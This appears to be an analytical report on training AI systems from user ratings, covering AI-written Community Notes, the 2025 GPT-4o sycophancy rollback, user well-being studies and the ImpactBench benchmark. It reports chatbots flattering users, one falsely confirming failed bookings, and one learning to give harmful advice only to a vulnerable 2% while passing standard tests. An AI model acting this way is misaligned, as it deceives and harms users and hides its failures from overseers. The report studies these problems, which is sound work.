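*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a paper by X staff and outside academics, had proposed something similar a year earlier. It suggested training a language model with the note effect itself as the reward, by analogy with RLHF, and called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. Miller and colleagues describe the Grok model's training only in general terms, so it isn't clear how closely X followed that plan.

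In June 2026 the system drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted notes about 40,000 times, but only about 3,600 succeeded. By X's figures, it still used volunteers' ratings efficiently, writing 52 percent of the notes shown while using 22 percent of all ratings. The number of notes X shows each day, including those by both people and AI systems, grew by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a collaborative version that X has tested, in which an AI system revises its draft in response to ratings and written suggestions.

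The ratings suggest that quality hasn't suffered. R Street Institute found that 18.0 percent of AI notes reached the public in the first seven months, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. Among notes that got a verdict, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes succeeded. Raters praised the AI notes for directness, sourcing and neutral tone, but often considered them unnecessary. The AI notes' advantage seems to have shrunk as the volume grew. By DiResta's count, which includes deleted notes, about 9 percent of the notes from X's accounts succeed.

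All of these results use the same ratings that X trained the system to earn, so they can't show whether it has learned to sound convincing instead of being right. The 97 percent accuracy figure can't show this either, because it comes from notes that people wrote before AI writers arrived. Notes have to cite sources, which raters can check, so people would probably notice a sharp fall in accuracy, but they might miss a slow one. Independent fact-checkers could measure accuracy by grading a random sample of AI notes every few months, as long as X kept their grades out of the training data. A sample of 1,000 notes would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at most.

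### Gaming the ratings

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a vote, because a thousand supporters on one side count for little. But the model estimates people's viewpoints only from how they have rated other notes. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, showed in simulations that a coordinated group could rate in ways that made its members look politically diverse, then agree on a chosen note. They found that, among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 percent over the threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other defences, and X has since added protections against this kind of attack.

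They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Laprevotte shows that a lukewarm positive rating can also pull a strong note below the threshold, because the score is close to an average. Neither effect is likely to matter often, but an attacker can look for the cases where it does.

Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In Laprevotte's tests of X's system, one established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could promote 4.0 percent. Under the proposed rule, one account could suppress 5.6 percent and five could promote 17.7 percent. A platform that makes notes easier to publish has to accept some risk that accounts will promote bad ones.

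Honest raters also have an incentive to distort their ratings. New contributors can write notes only after earning enough points for ratings that match a note's eventual status. The best way to earn those points is to guess what the consensus will be, which makes the ratings less independent than the model assumes.

### Truths that divide people

The note effect measures agreement about helpfulness, and a true correction can fail to get that agreement. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta describes a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim relied on a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken during an update. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none passed. These notes would be like Note A in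 the invented example above, however good their sources were.

The best defence of the rule is that the people who need a correction have to find it credible. If X showed notes that one side had rejected, that side might stop believing any of them. ISD calls this a "paradox of consensus", in which the programme may keep broad trust only by avoiding the most controversial subjects. That trade-off may be reasonable for a label under a post, but it makes the score a poor measure of a platform's epistemic health, because the score would look fine while the most divisive falsehoods went uncorrected.

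The model can also count one-sided support as consensus. X describes each person's viewpoint with a single number to avoid overfitting until there is more data, according to X's explanation quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). But people disagree about more than one thing. If supporters of one side in a foreign war are spread evenly between left and right, the model could count their approval of a note as agreement across the left-right divide.

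Training AI writers on the ratings probably widens the gap on divisive subjects. X limits how many notes an AI account can submit according to its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 20 percent allows 500 notes a day, and 10 percent allows only 50. If a writer with a 20 percent hit rate devoted half its notes to disputed election claims, and all of those notes got plenty of ratings but no agreement, its hit rate would fall to 10 percent and it would lose nine-tenths of its daily allowance. X's own system avoids this by predicting which posts will end up with a successful note and skipping most of the rest. In the largest pool of candidate posts, it skips 83 percent without drafting a note.

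## User ratings and flattery in ChatGPT

X trains its note-writing system on ratings from people who often disagree with each other and can check a note's sources. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT using a signal that is easier to collect, whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or validating them more than the facts justify.

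### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed the chatbot's memory and gave it fresher information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the "primary reward signal" that had been holding sycophancy in check.

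An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the reward for an answer is

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × rating score

where w is the weight on signals that favour pleasing answers. A candid answer has a main score of 0.8 and a rating score of 0.5. A flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w = 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. So two new signals with a weight of 0.2 each could both pass a separate test and still produce a flatterer when combined.

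OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its post reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* gives a more definite account, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

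OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. GPT-4o learned from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quoted on ziyunli's personal website. Early versions trained heavily on these comparisons hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked the model. Engineers kept using this feedback in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

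### Why the trials looked good

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users liked it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so the A/B test was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading.

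The people who tried the model by hand were more doubtful. OpenAI says some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said users preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because it trusted the user data over its testers' doubts.

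The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users then posted many examples of the chatbot's overeager tone on social media (Fortune, 2025). When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than older versions.

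Thumbs ratings easily met the conditions of affordability and adoption, since users supply them for free and OpenAI put them straight into the reward. Their validity was the problem. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up could mean that an answer was right or merely pleasant to read. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Even that might not be enough, because users can stay satisfied with flattery for years.

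### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that this could get much worse. The researchers started with a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which gave conversations the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the liked conversations and away from the disliked ones.

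Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that. The researchers had designed those users to reward such answers, which makes the result less surprising.

A second experiment is more worrying. Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible, with hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to pick them out, and gave harmful advice to them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Some invented approval rates show why training favours this:

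| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice only for the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A company watching average approval would see a gain of 1.4 points and probably release the model.

The safeguards the researchers tried worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

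The experiment shows that a general flattery test can miss a chatbot that flatters selectively, a serious limitation for the kind of test OpenAI promised to add. It doesn't show that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable people, because no real people took part, the conversations were only one or two turns long, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters.

### What flattery does to users

The best evidence from real people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science. They first measured how common sycophancy was by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

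They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot instructed to approve of what they had done, and half one instructed to disapprove. Afterwards the participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Difference with the approving chatbot |
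|---|---|
| How right was I? | +1.03 |
| Am I willing to apologize or make amends? | −0.49 |
| How good were the chatbot's responses? | +0.46 |
| Would I use it again for similar questions? | +0.61 |

A developer who collected only ratings and return visits would see only the last two rows and conclude that the approving chatbot was better. People also trusted it more. In one of the other experiments, researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

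These results need two qualifications. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares flattery with harsh disapproval, and without a neutral chatbot it can't show how much of the gap comes from each. Also, the participants' own conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been right. The experiments using imagined conflicts avoid the second problem, because Reddit users had already judged the person to be at fault, and the effects on judgment there were larger.

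"Dependence" in the title is also a strong word for what people said they would do after a single conversation, since nobody tracked whether they came back. Anderson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of judgment outside personal conflicts, by J. Y. Bo and others, in which sycophantic models misled novices trying to solve problems.

### Return visits after the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Its competitor Anthropic had had a sycophancy test since 2022. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI said the new model was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

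OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It started reminding users to take breaks during long sessions, and wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how. But it still looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that ChatGPT was useful, and the flattering April version had done well on this measure.

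Many users objected to the repair. The newsletter Platformer reported a large backlash when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o, and some people told the company that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. His memo also referred to user signals like those that had shaped GPT-4o.

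It is clearer that OpenAI has changed its stated goals than that it has changed how it uses ratings. In its posts about the episode, OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave ratings in April 2025 or how much it has given them since.

### Tests for distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI has published far more about its work on specific harms. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on three problems: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad responses, then used it to train the model and track its performance. About 0.15 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of emotional reliance, which includes becoming attached to ChatGPT and neglecting relationships or obligations as a result. That would be 1.2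 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

The company reports three kinds of evidence that undesired responses became rarer. The failure rates below for the automated test are calculated from its pass rates.

| Problem | Fall in live conversations | Fall on the automated test | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
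| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, as do the baseline tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The clinicians' figures are smaller even though they compare the October version with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had already reported that the August version gave over 25 percent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor responses, the August version would give at most 75 and the October version 61, a drop of at most 19 percent between the two GPT-5 versions. The comparison is rough because the tests used different conversations, but it suggests that the model improved more by the standards OpenAI had trained it on than by clinicians' judgment.

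The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. The model's score of 97 percent compliance on emotional reliance in OpenAI's automated test mostly shows how well it follows the company's guide. Users' health might have improved too, but none of these tests measured it.

OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and later work dealt with this more specific weakness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, along with training to recognize risk that builds gradually. Safe responses rose by 50 percent in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI then checked whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found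 that users had no meaningful preference either way. Using people's preferences to check for side effects seems much safer than training the model to maximize those preferences.

### Complaints, lawsuits and the tests themselves

Public complaints, rather than a better measure, probably forced the April withdrawal. OpenAI was also watching internal signals that weekend, but its release process included neither a sycophancy test nor its research on emotional reliance, and results on its existing measures had supported the launch.

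Lawsuits can't explain why the later work began. OpenAI's head of safety systems was presenting plans to protect vulnerable users in June 2025, and by 4 August the company had consulted more than 90 physicians. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself, didn't sue until later that month. Liability may well have made the work faster and broader, though. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in long conversations after they sued, and by November it faced five wrongful-death suits.

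The specific tests probably made a difference of their own. The August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI already considered less sycophantic, passed only 27 percent of the automated test on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. Seven weeks later the updated model passed 92 percent. Engineers could use the clinicians' examples to see which answers to change, which they couldn't have learned from pressure alone. A narrow harm is also easier to train against than low well-being, because experts can read a conversation and point to the bad reply.

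The demand to bring back GPT-4o showed that public pressure can also work against safety. By mid-October Altman was ready to let ChatGPT act more like a friend again, and OpenAI let customers choose its personality. Later that month the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The company can now check whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more dependent, but it hasn't said what result would stop a release.

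## AI companies' studies of their users' well-being

OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance grade ChatGPT's responses. To learn how its users are doing, a company has to ask them, preferably more than once. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this and compared the answers with their own usage logs, which outsiders rarely see. Two randomized trials by other researchers provide a check on the companies' findings.

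### Time spent with a chatbot

OpenAI ran its study with the MIT Media Lab and released it in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a more distant and professional voice. They assigned the daily task the same way, as a personal conversation, a practical one or anything the person liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

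By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely than at the start, but they socialized less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it.

People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and socialized less, and the heaviest users also became more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign how long anyone used it, so it may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Participants who started out lonelier did have more emotional conversations.

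After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people given either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people given text. But the version people got probably affected how long they used it, since the engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking, people who spent the same time on different versions may not be comparable, and adjusting for time undoes part of the benefit of randomizing.

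Also, only 39 percent of the 2,539 people the team recruited completed the trial. The team first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so it would have missed any effect that appeared in the first few days.

Alongside the trial, OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most hardly ever triggered a given classifier, but a few triggered it in over half their conversations. Over time, these signs mostly held steady or became rarer, but they became more common for a small group of users. If chatbots do serious harm, it is probably concentrated in a group like that.

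Anthropic found a much weaker link between heavy use and well-being. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that people's well-being is more closely tied to how they approach AI than to how much they use Claude, the company's chatbot. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and followed up with 624 of them in September. Its earlier AI-led interviews, for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, had asked about hopes and concerns.

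*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports almost no correlation between well-being and hours on Claude, days of use or number of conversations. The top 5 percent and top 1 percent of users weren't significantly worse off either, though those groups would have included only about 110 and 22 people.

OpenAI and MIT asked about loneliness and dependence, while Anthropic asked about broader areas of life, so their results can both be right. The two companies' heavy users probably differ too. Heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but this could just be because well-paid people use it more.

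### Deliberate use and the fall in capability

Anthropic also scored "intentionality", meaning whether people use AI by choice and feel in control of it. In March, 86 percent said their use was a considered choice, but 38 percent said they sometimes opened an AI tool out of habit. According to Huxiu, people with higher intentionality scores did better on all four of Anthropic's well-being measures.

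| Measure | Positive in March | Correlation with intentionality | Change by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-understanding | 85% | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | 60% | 0.29 | Not significant |
| Capability | 92% | 0.21 | From 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Life satisfaction | 70% | 0.17 | Not significant |

These links are modest. Intentionality explains 13 percent of the variation in self-understanding and 3 percent in life satisfaction. The questionnaire may produce some of the correlation, because someone who says they know why they hold their opinions will probably also say they have thought about why they use AI. Some people also rate everything highly. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the correlations with self-understanding and relationships held up fairly well, but the other two weakened.

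Age may also confound the results. Average intentionality is 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 and 4.50 among those 65 and over, who may be more settled in their views and friendships for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if deliberate use does make people better off, developers can't easily train a chatbot to produce it, because deliberateness is partly a trait of the user.

Capability was the only one of the four measures to change significantly over the six months. The biggest drop, 0.12 points, was in whether people felt they were still gaining knowledge and skills. Among people aged 18 to 24, overall capability fell by 0.27, three times the average. Anthropic pointed out that many young people start a course or a job in September, which could easily make them feel less capable. It also found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. The fall could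 also be due to chance, because four independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one significant result when nothing has changed.

Anthropic interviewed 535 Claude users about their skills. Of these, 80 percent said they had improved or gained at least one skill, and 15 percent said one had declined. However, 69 percent of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI. Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills or survey people who don't use Claude, so it couldn't say whether AI was responsible for the changes users reported.

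People who had handed a skill over to AI, or felt one fading, didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may now count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, the meaning of the question changes as people use the product. A programmer could give the same answer in March and September despite losing the ability to write code unaided, which the question was supposed to track.

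### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from randomly chosen people avoids many of these difficulties. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

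Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, an effect about as large as the gain in well-being from leaving Facebook for a month in 2018. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported by others, without spending significantly less time working. In written answers, 7.7 percent described asking friends, family or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Similarly, in Anthropic's interviews about relationships, 7 percent of users said they had begun turning to AI instead of other people.

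The statistical evidence for the main result is weak. Its p-value was 0.028, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD. Zhao and colleagues had registered two primary hypotheses, one on loneliness and one on emotional state, and a simple correction for testing both would require a p-value below 0.025. Emotional state and broader psychological well-being didn't change significantly during the two weeks. Participants also knew which group they were in, and giving up AI for two weeks may have made them more likely to notice their friends.

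A follow-up two weeks later found a larger difference in loneliness, 0.16 SD. The group that went without AI for two weeks rather than one day also felt more competent, by 0.18 SD, although the groups had not differed significantly in competence when the two-week break ended. This result is consistent with the fall in capability among Claude users and comes from a randomized experiment, so it makes Anthropic's finding somewhat more credible. But 76 percent of the two-week group answered the follow-up, compared with 66 percent of the one-day group. If people who had enjoyed the break were more likely to answer, the follow-up would overstate its benefits.

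People who had held an account for longer benefited more from the break, but hours of daily use made no difference. A company that tracks only screen time could therefore miss the people its product has affected most.

Lennart Luettgau and colleagues tested the effects of AI advice specifically, in a 2025 trial that Anderson and colleagues cite. They recruited about 2,300 people to represent the British public and asked some of them to discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Later, three-quarters of this group said they had followed its advice. After two to three weeks, the group was no better off than people who had only chatted casually with GPT-4o. Since both groups talked to an AI system, the trial can't show what would have happened if people had taken their problems to a friend.

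Luettgau's study is the only one of these with a sample designed to resemble the general public. The trial that took AI away accepted only people who would give it up for $40 a week, so it probably left out those most attached to it. Anthropic found that Claude users were about as satisfied with their lives as respondents to the World Values Survey, but this is weak reassurance because the sample left out anyone who had quit Claude after it made them miserable.

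### Conversations that users rate highly

Companies can also look for harm in the conversations themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

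One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. In one typical pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and people appeared to send them unchanged. Some users later regretted messages like these, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

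Estimates for the rarest categories depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. Over 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If it wrongly marked 0.05 percent of harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the conversations behind the 0.076 percent figure would be mistakes. The study may also have undercounted cases, because the screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted, and most people who come to regret a chatbot's advice probably never go back to say so.

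Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than average, for all three kinds of harm. The same pattern was behind the flattering update to GPT-4o, another company's model. Risky conversations also became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kinds of people who click the buttons may have changed.

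They also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher and didn't reliably discourage such answers. Developers therefore can't assume that a general instruction to be harmless covers this kind of damage.

### One score for thousands of replies

If immediate ratings are misleading, companies could instead train chatbots on how users are doing months later, but they would face the credit-assignment problem: working out which of many actions led to a delayed result. Each user would supply a single well-being score after receiving perhaps 1,000 replies. The simplest form of reinforcement learning would make all 1,000 more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low, regardless of what each reply had contributed.

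Suppose, for illustration, that six months of candid replies leave people 0.05 standard deviations better off than six months of comforting ones, and that every reply contributes equally to the difference. A developer could give one group only candid replies and another only comforting ones, or choose between the two at random for each reply.

| What the developer randomizes | Variation in well-being it explains | Users needed for an 80% chance of detection |
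|---|---|---|
| The chatbot each user gets | 0.06% | About 12,500 |
| Each of 1,000 replies | 0.00006% | About 12.5 million |

The second design needs 1,000 times as many users because nearly everyone gets close to 500 replies of each kind, so there is little difference between users to learn from. The number of users needed grows in proportion to the number of replies each user gets.

The cheaper design works if the developer already suspects that candour matters. Training has to discover which of a reply's many features matter, so it is closer to the expensive design. In both designs, the effect of candour is small compared with the effects of other events in users' lives. Losing a job is associated with a drop in well-being about eight times as large as the total benefit of candour in this example.

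Slow measurement is also a problem. OpenAI substantially changed how GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations within about seven weeks in 2025, so a six-month survey would partly describe a chatbot that no longer existed. Anderson and colleagues expect that when the feedback that matters is sparse and noisy, training will drift towards whatever feedback is plentiful, which in practice is immediate approval.

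### Follow-up questions, simulated hindsight and behaviour

Asking about one conversation at a time makes it much easier to trace a result to particular replies. If a chatbot advises someone to apologize to their sister, asking two weeks later how it went links the result to perhaps ten replies instead of a thousand. Luettgau's trial shows that researchers can collect answers on that timescale.

However, a company would hear only from people who chose to answer, and Anthropic's six-month follow-up covered 28 percent of its original sample. Users can report that they regret sending a message a chatbot wrote, but some of the worst cases would look like successes. Someone who now wrongly believes that their family is spying on them, because a chatbot agreed with them, would probably call the conversation very helpful.

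In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues presented a method for rating a chatbot's advice in hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. A language model simulates what would happen if someone took the advice, such as buying a recommended product and finding that it lacked a feature they needed. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice. In tasks about shopping, restaurants and online courses, chatbots trained on these ratings met people's needs better than chatbots trained on immediate feedback, including in evaluations by people.

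Those tasks suit the method because a product either has the feature or it doesn't. But nobody can simulate with much confidence whether someone will be happier a year after leaving their partner. If the simulator makes the same errors about people as the chatbot, training could reinforce those errors.

Developers have made the most progress with measures of the chatbot's own behaviour, such as whether it flatters users or encourages them to depend on it. A language model can score every reply for these behaviours immediately, with far less doubt about which reply led to the score. OpenAI took this approach in its work with clinicians, and Sharma and colleagues' categories could be used the same way.

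Anthropic's survey provides a little evidence that such scores are related to how users are doing. Huxiu reports that people who rated their own capability higher had received fewer sycophantic replies. But confident people may ask for reassurance less often, and they were more likely to use Claude for work. An experiment could settle this by giving some people a more flattering chatbot and others a less flattering one for several months, then asking about their relationships and work as well as their opinion of the chatbot.

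### Well-being in training and release decisions

OpenAI has said publicly that it uses its measure of emotional reliance in both training and safety testing, which is real adoption. But a model could pass those tests while its users became lonelier. Using people's own later reports to decide how to train a model or whether to block it would be a bigger commitment.

The best evidence that Anthropic's studies have influenced Claude is a drop in its sycophancy. In spring 2026, 8 percent of its conversations with women and 2.6 percent of those with men contained clearly sycophantic replies, according to Huxiu. By September the figures were 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Anthropic thinks its work on reducing sycophancy may be part of the reason. If so, measuring sycophancy has helped to reduce it substantially in a major chatbot.

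Some of the fall could have come from changes in what people talked about. The gap between women and men in spring shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3 when counted per user and adjusted for the type of conversation, which shows how much the subject matters. A shift from personal conversations towards programming would therefore lower the sycophancy rate even if Claude hadn't changed.

None of the four well-being scores rose significantly over the same six months, and capability fell. Reducing flattery may still have helped, but by too little for the survey to detect. If each person's two answers correlate at about 0.6, as life-satisfaction answers did in Krueger and Schkade's two-week retest, a survey of 624 people can reliably detect an average change only if it is at least about 0.1 SD. Removing flattery from a few percent of conversations would probably change the average by less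 than that. Anthropic could get a clearer answer by keeping a random group of users on the older model, but that would mean knowingly giving them the more flattering chatbot.

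## Public benchmarks of how AI affects people

Outsiders can test how any public model behaves, though they can't keep a random group of Claude's users on an older model. Several groups have built benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing AI models) of how chatbots treat their users. In October 2026, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California's Neely Center and other institutions released ImpactBench, which combines tests from 26 sources. If its scores reflect what happens to users, a developer could check a new model before release without waiting months for survey answers.

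### How an expert's concern becomes a score

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe how they create metrics mostly with language models. A clinician, teacher or other expert submits a concern, with evidence that it matters and examples of good and bad replies. A language model turns the concern into metrics, each of which is one observable behaviour marked as desirable or undesirable, such as inviting users to weigh their options. The research team then checks the wording. Many of the metrics come from older benchmarks, which the team converted to the same format.

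Another model writes three situations for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. In one example, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to choose. A third model plays the learner for up to six turns. It has hidden instructions to make the chatbot fail and to apply a particular kind of pressure at set points, such as mentioning on the third turn that enrolment closes soon.

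An LLM judge then reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred, without being told whether it is desirable. A chatbot that only listed the pros and cons of each course would fail this metric, because it never asked the learner to think about them. The team collected 48,540 conversations by testing ten models in six situations for each of 809 metrics.

### What the ten models did

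| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Mental and emotional health | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| All 809 metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The scoring method probably explains part of the gap between the two columns. A chatbot has up to six turns to show a desirable behaviour and usually needs to do so only once, but it has to avoid an undesirable behaviour in every turn. If the turns were independent, the overall figures would mean that models showed a given desirable behaviour in about 18 percent of turns and a given undesirable one in about 10 percent. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also warn that the gap doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful.

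Some metrics look faulty. On seven metrics about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every conversation, and the team says it needs to audit the scoring before attributing the failures to the models. Only one conversation in 60 avoided inviting the user to continue, possibly because the judge counted ordinary offers of further help as invitations.

Other failures are open to dispute. A simulated user who was deciding whether to relocate for a job grew tired of conditional advice and demanded a definite answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." It later wrote that it had been too certain. The team counts this as taking over the user's decision, but some people would say the chatbot finally answered the question.

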